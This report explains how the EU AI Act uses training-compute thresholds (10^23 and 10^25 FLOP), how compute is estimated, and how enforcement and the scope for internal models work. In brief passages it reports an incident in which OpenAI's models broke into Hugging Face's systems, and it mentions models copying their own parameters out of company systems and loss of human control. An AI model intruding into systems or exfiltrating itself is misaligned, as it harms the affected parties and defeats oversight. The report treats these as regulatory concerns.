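# Compute thresholds in European AI policy and the growth of training compute for frontier models

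## What is training compute, and why does European policy measure it?

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that computers perform to train an artificial intelligence model. For the largest models, this number has 27 digits. Developers use training compute to plan and budget their training runs, and European law has also used it since 2024. The European Union's AI Act sets stricter rules for the most advanced models, and it presumes that a model is in that class if its training took more than 10^25 operations.

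Training compute also matters to a different branch of European policy. The EU is helping to pay for large computing facilities where European companies and researchers could train their own models, and how large a facility needs to be depends on how much compute the training takes.

This report refers to three institutions throughout. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes EU laws and oversees their application. Its AI Office supervises general-purpose AI models, the AI Act's term for models that can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks. EuroHPC, a joint undertaking of the EU and participating states, funds and procures shared supercomputers.

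### Operations, speeds and powers of ten

Computers store most non-whole numbers in floating point, a format similar to scientific notation, with a string of digits and an exponent that places the decimal point. One addition or multiplication of such numbers is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. The AI Act's definition, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, is slightly wider and covers any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers. Training a model consists very largely of additions and multiplications, so counting them is a fair way to measure the computation involved.

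FLOP, the total number of operations, is sometimes confused with FLOP/s, the number of operations that a chip or a data centre can perform per second. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of a single Nvidia A100, a data-centre chip with a top speed of 312 trillion FLOP/s, which can perform 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week. At that pace it would need about a thousand years to reach 10^25 FLOP, so developers run thousands of chips in parallel.

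The usual reference chip today is the A100's successor, the H100, which has a peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP/s. Data centres contain many kinds of chip, so analysts convert their capacity into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would supply the same computing power. *Trends in AI*, a dashboard that the non-profit research institute Epoch AI updated in November 2026, puts the largest known AI data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, at 1.5 million H100-equivalents. Because H100-equivalents measure speed, calculating a total in FLOP also requires knowing how long the chips run and how close to their peak speed they work.

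The number 10^25 is a 1 followed by 25 zeros, or ten trillion trillion. Each step in the exponent is one order of magnitude, a factor of ten, so 10^26 is ten times as much as 10^25. Both 10^23 and 10^25 appear in the EU's rules, and they differ by a factor of 100.

According to Epoch AI's dashboard, training compute for frontier language models, the most compute-intensive of their time, grows 5 times per year, which is equivalent to doubling every 5.2 months or growing by 0.7 orders of magnitude per year. The figures match because a fivefold increase is 2.3 doublings, or one every 5.2 months, and the base-ten logarithm of 5 is 0.7. At this rate, compute grows 25 times in two years and 125 times in three. It increases tenfold in about 17 months, which is a short time for a law that sets a fixed threshold.

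### How developers train a language model

A language model is a neural network, which is made up of simple calculating units that act on one another. Its parameters are a very large set of numbers that determine how strongly they do so. Before training, the parameters are more or less random and the model produces gibberish. Text enters the model as tokens, which are words or fragments of words.

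In the first stage, pretraining, developers run a very large amount of text through the model. At each point, the model predicts the next token. The training software compares the prediction with the token that follows, calculates how much each parameter contributed to the error, and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. Researchers call the size of the error the loss. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, pretraining takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

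A simple rule for the amount of work follows from this procedure. Computing a prediction takes about two operations per parameter for each token, a multiplication and an addition. Calculating the corrections takes about four more. So:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, includes a calculation of the model's training compute. GPT-3 has about 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens is roughly 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP, the total in the paper. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) offer providers the same approximation for some large "dense" language models, in which every parameter is used to process every token.

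Pretraining produces a model that continues text, and post-training makes that model usable. Developers may train it further on selected examples of good answers, which is called fine-tuning. They may also apply reinforcement learning, in which the model generates answers, each answer receives a score, and the software adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. The score may reflect human preferences. In mathematics and programming, it can also come from an automatic check of whether the answer is right or the code works.

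Post-training used to account for only a small share of training compute. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) estimate that fine-tuning Meta's 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 on example answers took only about 1% as much compute as pretraining. For DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model trained to reason step by step, they estimate that post-training took about 20% of the total. Pretraining and post-training both alter the model's parameters and count as training.

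Inference is running the finished model, for instance to answer a question. The parameters stay fixed and only the prediction step remains, which takes about two operations per parameter per token. For GPT-3, this is about 350 billion operations per token of output, which is tiny compared with the training total but is repeated for every token of every answer. Newer "reasoning" models write out long intermediate steps before they reply, so they use far more inference compute per answer. A model's training compute does not include any of the computing used to serve users' requests.

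### Three models on one scale

The training compute of GPT-3, its successor GPT-4 and xAI's Grok 4 spans a little over three orders of magnitude, and the EU's 10^25 threshold falls between GPT-3 and GPT-4. The last column of the table divides each model's training compute by the peak speed of a single H100 to give the time that one chip would need.

| Model | Developer, year | Training compute (FLOP) | Relative to 10^25 | One H100 at peak speed |
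|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI, 2020 | 3.1 × 10^23 | 0.03 times | 10 years |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI, 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 2 times | 670 years |
| Grok 4 | xAI, 2025 | about 5 × 10^26 | 50 times | 16,000 years |

Only the GPT-3 figure comes from the developer. Epoch AI estimated GPT-4's compute from the hardware and the duration of the run, and grades the result as low-precision. The Grok 4 figure is less certain still, because it rests largely on public statements from xAI that Epoch AI describes as often vague. Even an error of a factor of two would be small compared with the differences between the models. GPT-4 took about 67 times as much compute as GPT-3, and Grok 4, which an Epoch AI summary lists as the largest known training run, took about 24 times as much as GPT-4.

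The EU's threshold is therefore roughly half the compute used to train GPT-4, a model that came out more than a year before the AI Act entered into force. Heim and Koessler estimate that 10^25 operations cost about $7 million in 2024. That covers only chip rental for the final training run, at a price they consider rather optimistic. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 cost $490 million and used 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity and 246 million hours of H100 time. A single H100 would take about 28,000 years to run for that many hours. The table's figure of 16,000 years is lower because it assumes peak speed, and chips in a real training run fall well short of that.

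### Why more compute has given more capable models

More parameters let a model represent more patterns, and more text gives it more patterns to learn. Both require more compute. Researchers have found, across many models and several orders of magnitude, that loss falls in a regular way as compute rises, a relationship they call a scaling law. Erben and colleagues reproduce data on 231 language models in which larger training runs clearly have lower loss. Models with lower loss in predicting text also tend to do better on practical tasks, from examination questions to programming.

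A model's performance also depends on how developers divide compute between model size and training data. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) estimated the best combination of the two for a range of compute budgets. By one of its methods, a budget of 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP suits a model with 1 billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens, while 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP suits one with 280 billion parameters trained on 7.1 trillion tokens. Between these budgets, compute grows about 100,000-fold, and parameters and tokens grow by similar factors, 280 and 355.

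A model with more parameters can take less compute to train, which is a good reason to count operations rather than parameters. The anonymous examples in the Commission's guidelines include a model with 600 million parameters, trained on 36 trillion tokens, that took 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP. Another has 3.8 billion parameters, more than six times as many, but was trained on only 3.3 trillion tokens and took 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP.

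The relationship holds best between models built with similar methods at about the same time. Methods improve, so comparing the training compute of models built several years apart can be quite misleading. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance falls by a factor of 2 to 6 each year. It also notes that OpenAI's GPT-5 probably took less training compute than the earlier GPT-4.5, yet outperforms it on a range of benchmarks. Epoch AI makes the same comparison but points out that it covers only the final training run. If the experiments before that run are included, GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5 did, so a model's training compute can understate the effort behind it.

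### One number, two uses

The AI Act uses training compute as a proxy for capability. Its stricter class is for models with "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. Nobody can test a model's capabilities before it exists, but a developer can estimate the compute of a training run before it begins, and has strong commercial reasons to do so. Heim and Koessler add that outside parties such as cloud companies can check the figure without seeing a developer's secrets, and that a developer who cuts compute to stay under a threshold will generally end up with a weaker model. High compute is also expensive, so a threshold tends not to affect small firms and university groups.

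Compute correlates with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk, but each correlation is imperfect, so Heim and Koessler call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk. They would use it as an initial filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look. The Commission is similarly cautious about the 10^23 threshold, which it treats as an indication that a model is general-purpose. In its guidelines, the Commission says that compute combines model size and quantity of data in one number that providers can estimate fairly easily. It also acknowledges that compute is an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities, and leaves room to change its approach.

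Regulators estimate the total compute used to train a given model, while infrastructure planners start with a target total and work out how many chips they would need to reach it, and in how many weeks. *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025) reports that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta could complete 23 runs of GPT-4's size in a month, whereas the original run took 90 to 100 days. Colossus 2, which is larger, has 1.5 million H100-equivalents. At peak speed, they would perform 10^25 operations in just under two hours, or in just under four at the 50% utilisation that the Commission assumes in its worked examples.

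European plans for public facilities give their size in chips. The AI Gigafactories, the largest sites that the EU intends to support, were originally designed to have about 100,000 advanced chips each. Converting a chip count to FLOP requires knowing which chips they are, what share of peak speed they achieve and how long a single project can use them. If a facility is meant to train a frontier model, the relevant comparison is with the compute that such models will need when it opens, which may be several times what they needed when the planners chose its size.

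## What does EU law attach to each compute threshold?

The AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose AI model to meet documentation and copyright duties. If the model poses systemic risk, the provider must also test it for dangers, reduce them and report serious incidents. Training compute helps determine whether a model counts as general-purpose, with a threshold of 10^23 FLOP, and whether it counts as posing systemic risk, with a threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

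The two thresholds have different legal weight. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, wrote 10^25 into Article 51 of the Act. The 10^23 figure comes from guidelines that the European Commission published in July 2025. The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission intends to base its enforcement on the guidelines.

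### 10^23: which models are general-purpose

The Act requires a general-purpose model to perform a wide range of tasks competently and to show "significant generality". A developer cannot easily check a model against that wording, although recital 98, in the Act's preamble, mentions models with at least a billion parameters and a large amount of training data.

Under the European Commission's guidelines, a model should count as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate either language, as text or speech, or images or video from text. By the usual approximation, a model with one billion parameters reaches 10^23 FLOP after about 17 trillion training tokens. The Commission singles out language because it considers that models that generate it can communicate, store knowledge and reason, a wider range of abilities than any other type of output brings.

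The draft that the Commission published for consultation in April 2025 set the threshold at 10^22 FLOP, which the same model would have reached after 1.7 trillion tokens. The Commission explains the change in a footnote to the final text. Several of its reference models had used less than 10^23 FLOP, but academic groups and research non-profits had trained them purely for research, and the Commission decided that they did not represent the models the Act is meant to cover.

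The criterion is only an indication. The Commission gives examples of hypothetical models trained with 10^24 FLOP, ten times the threshold, that are still not general-purpose. A chess program and a weather model do not meet the criterion because they generate neither language nor images or video from text. A speech transcription model meets it because it generates text, but the Commission would not class it as general-purpose because transcription is all it does well. The same applies to models that only read text aloud, sharpen images or compose songs. An unusually versatile model can also be general-purpose with less than 10^23 FLOP. Developers of large specialised models therefore still have to judge how general their models are, and the guidelines give no numerical test for this. The Commission may use benchmarks in future.

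### 10^25: which models pose systemic risk

Under Article 51, a general-purpose model belongs to the more strictly regulated class if it has high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Commission can specify benchmarks and other technical tools for judging this. Whether or not it does, the Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities once the cumulative compute used to train it exceeds 10^25 FLOP.

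In its guidelines, the European Commission accepts that the capability needed to rank among the most advanced models will rise over time, but the compute threshold stays fixed unless the Commission uses its power to amend it. If frontier training compute keeps growing fivefold each year, a new model that took 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP will be less and less likely to meet the legal definition, yet under the current threshold the Act will still presume that it does. The provider of such a model will then have to argue against that presumption.

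The Commission can also designate a model that is below the threshold. It may act on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the Scientific Panel, which consists of 60 independent experts according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). It must conclude that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models with high-impact capabilities. Annex XIII of the Act lists the criteria:

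- the number of parameters;
- the quality or size of the training data, measured for example in tokens;
- the training compute, in FLOP or as indicated by the cost, duration or energy use of training;
- the types of input and output, including special ones such as biological sequences;
- results on benchmarks and evaluations, taking into account the model's autonomy, its ability to learn new tasks and the tools it can use;
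- its reach in the EU market, which the Act presumes to be high once the model is available to at least 10,000 registered business users established in the EU;
- the number of registered end-users.

The last two criteria concern how widely people use a model, so a popular model could qualify without being among the largest. The reference to biological sequences is relevant to models such as ESM3, which generates proteins and was trained with about a tenth of the threshold compute.

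Designation depends on the authorities finding the model themselves. Until the Commission adopts further benchmarks, the duty to notify applies under its guidelines only when a model crosses 10^25 FLOP or when a developer makes a large modification to a model already in the stricter class. A developer who matched the capabilities of frontier models with 8 × 10^24 FLOP would not have to report anything, so the Commission or the panel would have to notice the model. Better training methods make this more likely.

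The provider of a designated model must comply from the moment the Commission informs it of the decision. After six months, it can ask for a reassessment if it has new, detailed and objective reasons. If the Commission maintains the designation, the provider can ask again six months later.

### Notifying the Commission and contesting the presumption

A provider must notify the European Commission without delay, and within two weeks, once its model has passed 10^25 FLOP or once it knows that the model will. For most large models, the provider knows before the model passes the threshold, because companies plan their compute in advance. The Commission expects them to estimate the total before the main pretraining run starts. If the estimate exceeds the threshold, the two-week period begins before the model has been trained.

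A provider whose estimate is below the threshold must keep tracking its compute during and after training, because further post-training could take the model above it. The notification must give the compute to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, and describe how the provider arrived at it. If a provider fails to notify the Commission, the Commission can still designate the model and fine the provider.

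With its notification, the provider may argue that its model, exceptionally, does not present systemic risks, but it bears the burden of proof. The most direct argument is that the model is not among the most advanced, which the provider can support with benchmark results or, for an unfinished model, with forecasts of them. The Commission also strongly advises providers to submit details of the architecture, the training data and the tools the model will use. It will consider how far the compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, which should make the case easier for a model just above the threshold than for one at ten times the threshold.

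The Commission rules out the argument that safety measures have made a model safe. In its view, a model with safeguards still poses systemic risks that need ongoing assessment, and the safeguards count towards the provider's duties under Article 55.

A provider that contests the presumption must keep meeting its duties while the Commission considers its arguments. If the Commission accepts them, the duties end when it informs the provider. If it intends to reject them, it first sends the provider a draft of the decision, and the provider can respond. After a final rejection, the model counts as having been in the stricter class since it met the condition. After an acceptance, the provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially, and the Commission can still designate the model later under Annex XIII.

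### Companies that modify someone else's model

Many companies take an existing model and train it further. The Act does not specify when such a company becomes the provider of a new model, so the European Commission uses another compute threshold to decide. The company becomes a provider if its modification uses more than one third of the compute used to train the original model.

A modifier may not know the original figure and may be unable to estimate it. In that case the Commission substitutes a third of the relevant legal threshold:

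- for an original model with systemic risk, a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP;
- for any other general-purpose model, a third of 10^23, or about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP.

Suppose a company adapts a model with 70 billion parameters whose developer trained it on 15 trillion tokens. The original training took 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion, or 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, so the model is below the systemic-risk threshold. The company would become a provider if it used a third of that compute, or 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP, to adapt the model. Training all the parameters on another 100 billion tokens would take 4.2 × 10^22 FLOP, one fiftieth of that amount. To reach it, the company would need to train on 5 trillion tokens.

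If the developer had never disclosed how many tokens it used and the company could not estimate the number, the fallback of 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP would apply. The same modification would exceed it, so the company would become a provider because it lacked that information. The difference between the two thresholds can be similar for larger models. A third of Grok 4's estimated training compute is about 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP, some 50 times the fallback for models with systemic risk. Developers therefore help their customers by publishing their training compute, and a modifier has a good reason to look for a usable outside estimate.

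The Commission prefers a relative threshold because the compute needed to train on a given amount of new data rises with the number of parameters. A fixed threshold would cover light changes to large models but miss thorough changes to small ones. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently reach the one-third threshold and describes the rule as primarily forward-looking.

For a general-purpose model without systemic risk, the modifier's duties as a new provider cover only the modification. It must document what it changed, and its copyright policy and training-data summary need to cover only the data it added. If the original model poses systemic risk, the modified model is presumed to pose it too. The modifier must then notify the Commission and take on all the systemic-risk duties, because the original developer could not have foreseen how such extensive retraining would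 change the risks.

### What providers in each class must do

Article 53 sets out the basic duties for all general-purpose models, Article 54 requires non-EU providers to appoint a representative in the EU, and Article 55 adds duties for models that pose systemic risk. Providers who release a model under a free and open-source licence are exempt from some of the basic duties, unless the model poses systemic risk.

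| Duty | General-purpose model | Open-source general-purpose model | Model with systemic risk, open-source or not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for the AI Office | Yes | No | Yes |
| Information for companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| EU representative, if the provider is outside the EU | Yes | No | Yes |
| Policy for complying with copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
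| Public summary of training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Notification to the Commission | No | No | Yes |
| Model evaluation, including adversarial testing | No | No | Yes |
| Assessment and reduction of systemic risks | No | No | Yes |
| Reporting of serious incidents | No | No | Yes |
| Cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure | No | No | Yes |

The technical documentation covers the model's architecture, training process and data, according to the European Commission's Q&A on the guidelines. The documentation also covers the compute and energy the provider used, so the AI Office can ask for compute figures even for a model far below 10^25 FLOP.

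The open-source exemption covers only some of the models commonly called open source. To qualify, a provider must publish the model's parameters and information about its architecture and use, and may not charge for access. A licence limited to research does not qualify, nor does one that requires extra permission once a product exceeds a certain number of users.

In the stricter class, adversarial testing means deliberately trying to make the model behave dangerously. The relevant risks are large ones, such as help with chemical or biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control over a model. The European Commission also counts certain security failures as serious incidents, including a model copying its own parameters out of the company's systems. Companies must assess and reduce risks throughout the model's lifecycle, which the Commission says begins with the main pretraining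 run.

Most of these duties are broadly worded, and the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, turns them into specific measures. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and, for models with systemic risk, safety and security. Signing is voluntary. The Commission focuses on checking whether signatories follow the code, and may reduce a fine because of their commitments. Other providers must show compliance in another way, for example by analysing the gaps between their own measures and the code's, and should expect more requests for information. A company that opts out of a chapter loses the benefits of signing for that part. In 2025, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta declined to sign the code.

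### How 10^25 came into the Act

The Commission's original proposal of April 2021 regulated AI by its intended use and had no separate rules for general-purpose models. ChatGPT was released in November 2022, while Parliament was still working on its position. In June 2023 Parliament voted for duties on all "foundation models", then a common term for large models that developers can adapt to many tasks.

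Negotiators nearly dropped the rules in the final negotiations. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy opposed binding requirements for foundation models and proposed codes of conduct instead. The compromise placed light duties on all general-purpose models and heavier ones on a few. Negotiators had no agreed test for dangerous capabilities, so in the political agreement of December 2023 they identified those few by a training compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP. This was a tenth of the reporting threshold of 10^26 FLOP that a US executive order had introduced weeks earlier.

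Very few models were above the threshold at the end of 2023, so it described the frontier reasonably well. When the Commission explained the agreement, it named OpenAI's GPT-4 and, as a likely second, Google DeepMind's Gemini, which Google had announced the same week. In recital 111 of the Act, the legislators called for an "initial" threshold and expected the Commission to adjust it.

### Enforcement so far

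The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, evaluate models itself, require changes, have a model withdrawn from the market and impose fines. The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the percentage sets the maximum for any company with a turnover above €500 million. The powers apply wherever a company has its headquarters, and refusing a request for information can itself lead to a fine (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

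The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. The lawyer Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55. Whether a company has trained a model with more than 10^25 FLOP therefore already affects what the AI Office asks it.

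Henna Virkkunen, the Commissioner responsible for technology, described the requests in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Some developers of the most advanced models had to explain how they prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give to outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model's use after release. The Commission did not ask others because it had already been in close contact with them. Separately, it asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright law. Virkkunen did not name the recipients.

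*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about recent safety incidents. The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response.

Several civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell want the Commission to go further. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, they call on EU leaders to follow up the requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. They also object that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and want the EU to be able to verify claims about compute use. This objection applies directly to the 10^25 threshold, because providers themselves estimate the figure they notify.

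Checking such numbers takes staff. In a report cited in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, Pour Demain, one of the groups behind the letter, judged the AI Office's planned staffing and budget inadequate and recommended having at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

Models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The European Commission applies this date throughout a model's lifecycle and treats everything the provider later builds on the same pretraining run as the same model. Under this interpretation, a version released in 2026 could still have until 2027 if it was built on the same pretraining run as a model that was on the market before the 2025 date. Providers do not have to retrain these older models where that is impossible or would be a disproportionate burden, but they must disclose and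 justify the gaps.

The EU amended the Act in the summer of 2026 without changing any of the compute rules. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which entered into force on 27 July, mainly gives companies more time to meet the requirements for "high-risk" AI systems, a separate category that covers uses such as recruitment and medical devices. None of its 43 amending points alters Articles 51 to 55, Annex XIII or the 2027 date for older models. *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, by the law firm Steptoe, likewise notes that the amendments neither suspend nor delay the duties for general-purpose models.

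The amendments did change some neighbouring provisions. The AI Office must now receive adequate resources, subject to the EU's budget procedure, and it gains sole responsibility for many AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying model. The amendments also make the Commission responsible for assessing codes of practice and remove its power to make a code valid throughout the EU by a formal act.

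### Models that companies keep for internal use

It is unclear whether the Act's requirements apply to a model that nobody outside the company developing it can use. If they do not, such a model is exempt however far its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The question became more urgent in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI later reported that a research model it used only internally had played the broadest confirmed role.

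The argument against coverage rests on the Act's definitions. Article 3 excludes models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before it places them on the market. A provider is someone who places a model on the market, which means first supplying it for distribution or use in the EU in the course of a commercial activity. *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a legal commentary on the Chinese business site Huxiu, concludes that these definitions create a structural gap because legislators wrote them with finished models in mind. Article 2, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), also excludes models that a company develops and puts into service solely for scientific research and development.

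Andrš (2026) argues the opposite in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, claiming that a model can fall under the Act even if the company never releases it. The European Commission's guidelines give this position some support. Their examples of placing a model on the market include purely internal use, provided that the use is essential to something the company offers to others or affects people's rights in the EU. An unreleased model that handles a company's insurance claims could easily qualify, and so, arguably, could one that writes much of the code for a product the company sells.

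The Commission's view of timing also brings some unreleased models into scope. If a company intends to sell a model, the lifecycle starts with pretraining and the duty to notify can arise before training ends, so months of internal testing are not exempt. A model that the company never intends to sell is harder to bring into scope. If the model is only studied, the research exclusion seems to fit. If the company's products also depend on work done with the model, the Commission's example seems to fit better, although it is unclear from the wording how essential that work must be, or whether it matters that the work takes place outside the EU.

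The same model may well do both. Andrš considers the question especially important for AI systems that help develop their successors, because this work often happens inside the company, and AI companies already report that their models are heavily involved in research. A developer could keep its most capable model for this work and sell only smaller ones. The Commission could use its example to argue that the larger model is covered, but a company that disagreed could take the matter to the Court of Justice, which is not bound by the guidelines.

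## How do you work out whether a model is over the threshold?

Providers estimate the training compute of their own models, and an annex to the European Commission's guidelines explains what they should count. They can calculate the total from the size of the model and the amount of training data, or from the number of chips and how long they ran. Outsiders often have neither set of figures for a commercial model, so they work from partial clues, and their estimates can easily be wrong by a factor of two.

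### What counts towards the total

The AI Act sets the 10^25 threshold for "cumulative" compute. According to recital 111, this includes compute used for all activities meant to improve a model's capabilities before deployment, such as pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. As a general rule, the Commission says providers should count all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities. Compute that directly updates the parameters always counts.

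| Activity | Counts towards 10^25? |
|---|---|
| Pretraining, fine-tuning and other post-training | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is not publicly accessible, including samples the developer discards | Yes |
| Training earlier models whose parameters the new model merges or reuses | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Training a parent model that the new model learns to imitate (distillation) | No |
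| Training auxiliary models, such as those that score answers in reinforcement learning | No |
| Exploratory research, and failed experiments in generating synthetic data | No |
| Evaluations and safety testing | No |
| Repeating calculations to save memory | No |

Synthetic data is training material that an AI model has produced. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the Commission counts the compute for all 100, because the developer needed all of them to find the best. This can put a model over the threshold. Suppose a developer trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, which takes 6 × 10^24 FLOP. The developer generated 2 trillion of those tokens with a larger in-house model, which has 500 billion parameters. At two operations per parameter per token, this adds 2 × 10^24 FLOP, and the total of 8 × 10^24 is below the threshold. If the developer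 instead generated ten times as much text and kept only the best tenth, generation took 2 × 10^25 FLOP, and the total of 2.6 × 10^25 is over the threshold. The compute used to train the larger model does not count in either case.

Generating answers during reinforcement learning also takes compute. The Commission does not discuss this compute separately, but its general rule seems to cover it. Erben and colleagues would count it too, because the answers depend on the current state of the model and are of little use for training another. Their example is AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Choosing each move took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP and training on it took only 10^11, so counting only the training step would have missed more than 99% of the computation.

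Erben and colleagues recommended not counting the compute used to generate reusable synthetic data, since a developer could buy or download such data instead, although they acknowledged that recital 111 mentions synthetic data generation. The Commission instead followed the recital and exempted only publicly accessible synthetic data, which a provider may not be able to distinguish from other public text.

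Erben and colleagues also differ from the Commission on reused models. They consider a developer that combines ten models, each trained with 10^25 FLOP, into one larger model. They would assign the larger model the compute of its largest component, 10^25 FLOP. The Commission would count the compute used to train all the combined parameters, which comes to 10^26 FLOP. If the components share a base model, it makes sense to count the base only once, as Erben and colleagues recommend for merged models, since the developer trained it only once.

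Compute spent on failed runs mostly doesn't count towards the total. The Commission excludes compute that improves a model only through what people learnt from it. It doesn't mention abandoned pretraining runs, but the same reasoning applies if none of the run's parameters or outputs end up in the final model. If the developer resumes training from a saved version, the compute used to reach that version counts towards the new model's total.

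The Commission uses a narrower definition for the 10^23 threshold, counting only compute that directly contributes to parameter updates. Compute used to generate private synthetic data therefore counts towards the 10^25 threshold but not the 10^23 one.

Providers may estimate training compute by any method, provided that in their best judgement the result is accurate to within 30% of the figure they report. They must also document their assumptions and uncertainties. If a provider reports 8 × 10^24 FLOP, the actual figure could be anywhere from 5.6 × 10^24 to 1.04 × 10^25. An error of that size could put any estimate between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.4 × 10^25 on the wrong side of the 10^25 threshold.

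### Calculating compute from the architecture

The architecture method uses the formula from the first section:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Two of the six operations belong to the forward pass, which produces the prediction. The other four belong to the backward pass, which calculates the corrections.

The backward pass goes through the layers in reverse order and does two calculations of about the same size for each layer. The first determines how the error depends on the layer's parameters, which is used to correct them. The second determines how the error depends on the layer's inputs, which is used to correct the earlier layers. Each calculation takes two operations per parameter, so with the two from the forward pass, the total is six. If a developer freezes some of the parameters during fine-tuning, the software can skip the first calculation for them, and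 Erben and colleagues count four operations for each of those parameters.

The formula leaves out attention, the part of a language model that relates each token to the others in the text. Attention takes more compute per token as the text gets longer. It adds little for texts of a few thousand tokens, but Erben and colleagues recommend a more detailed formula if developers train mainly on texts of more than 100,000 tokens. The European Commission limits the simple formula to "large" models, meaning those with significantly more parameters than one twelfth of the number of input tokens. Taken literally, this condition excludes very little, because a model with a billion parameters would meet it for inputs of almost 12 billion tokens.

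Many recent models have a mixture-of-experts design. Some of their layers consist of many parallel subnetworks, the "experts", and a small routing component sends each token to only a few of them. The other experts do no arithmetic for that token, so the formula should include only the active parameters, those that the model uses for any one token. The appendix to *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on training data, calculates the compute of open models in this way. One of them, Trinity Large, has 400 billion parameters, of which 13 billion are active, and its developers trained it on 17 trillion tokens:

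- with active parameters: 6 × 13 billion × 17 trillion ≈ 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP;
- with all parameters: 6 × 400 billion × 17 trillion ≈ 4.1 × 10^25 FLOP.

The correct figure is about an eighth of the EU threshold, and the wrong one is four times it. The Commission's version of the formula uses the "total number of model parameters", but it is offered only for dense models.

### Calculating compute from the hardware

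The hardware method starts from the chips:

training compute ≈ number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × seconds

Peak speed is the manufacturer's theoretical maximum in FLOP/s. Utilisation is the share of that speed the training run achieves, typically between 20% and 60% for language models, according to Erben and colleagues. It falls short of 100% because parts of a chip stand idle while data moves through memory or while a calculation waits for an earlier result. If the number of chips changes during training, the provider calculates each period separately and adds up the results.

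A company knows how many chips it used and for how long, but it has to measure utilisation, and an outsider usually has to guess it. An example in the guidelines suggests how large the error can be. "Model H", a language model with one billion parameters, took 370,000 hours of H100 time, which the European Commission converts to 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP by assuming 50% utilisation. The architecture formula gives the same result only if the model was trained on about 108 trillion tokens, three times the largest dataset in the Commission's other examples. Either utilisation was far below 50%, or the chips spent much of that time on other work. For comparison, *UberWeb* puts Llama 3.2 1B, a model of the same size that Meta trained on 9 trillion tokens, at 5.4 × 10^22 FLOP, which is below the 10^23 threshold.

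A hardware estimate covers everything that ran on the chips, whatever the training technique. That makes it hard to overlook a stage of training, but the total may include evaluations and abandoned experiments that the guidelines exclude. It may also include repeated calculations, because developers often save memory by discarding intermediate results of the forward pass and recalculating them for the backward pass. Repeating the whole forward pass adds two operations per parameter per token to the usual six. This gives the chips a third more work, but the extra work does not count as training compute.

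The estimate leaves out computation done on other companies' chips. If a provider pays to use a competitor's model to generate private training data, that compute should count, but the provider does not know what hardware the model runs on or how many parameters it has.

### Llama 3.1 405B by both methods

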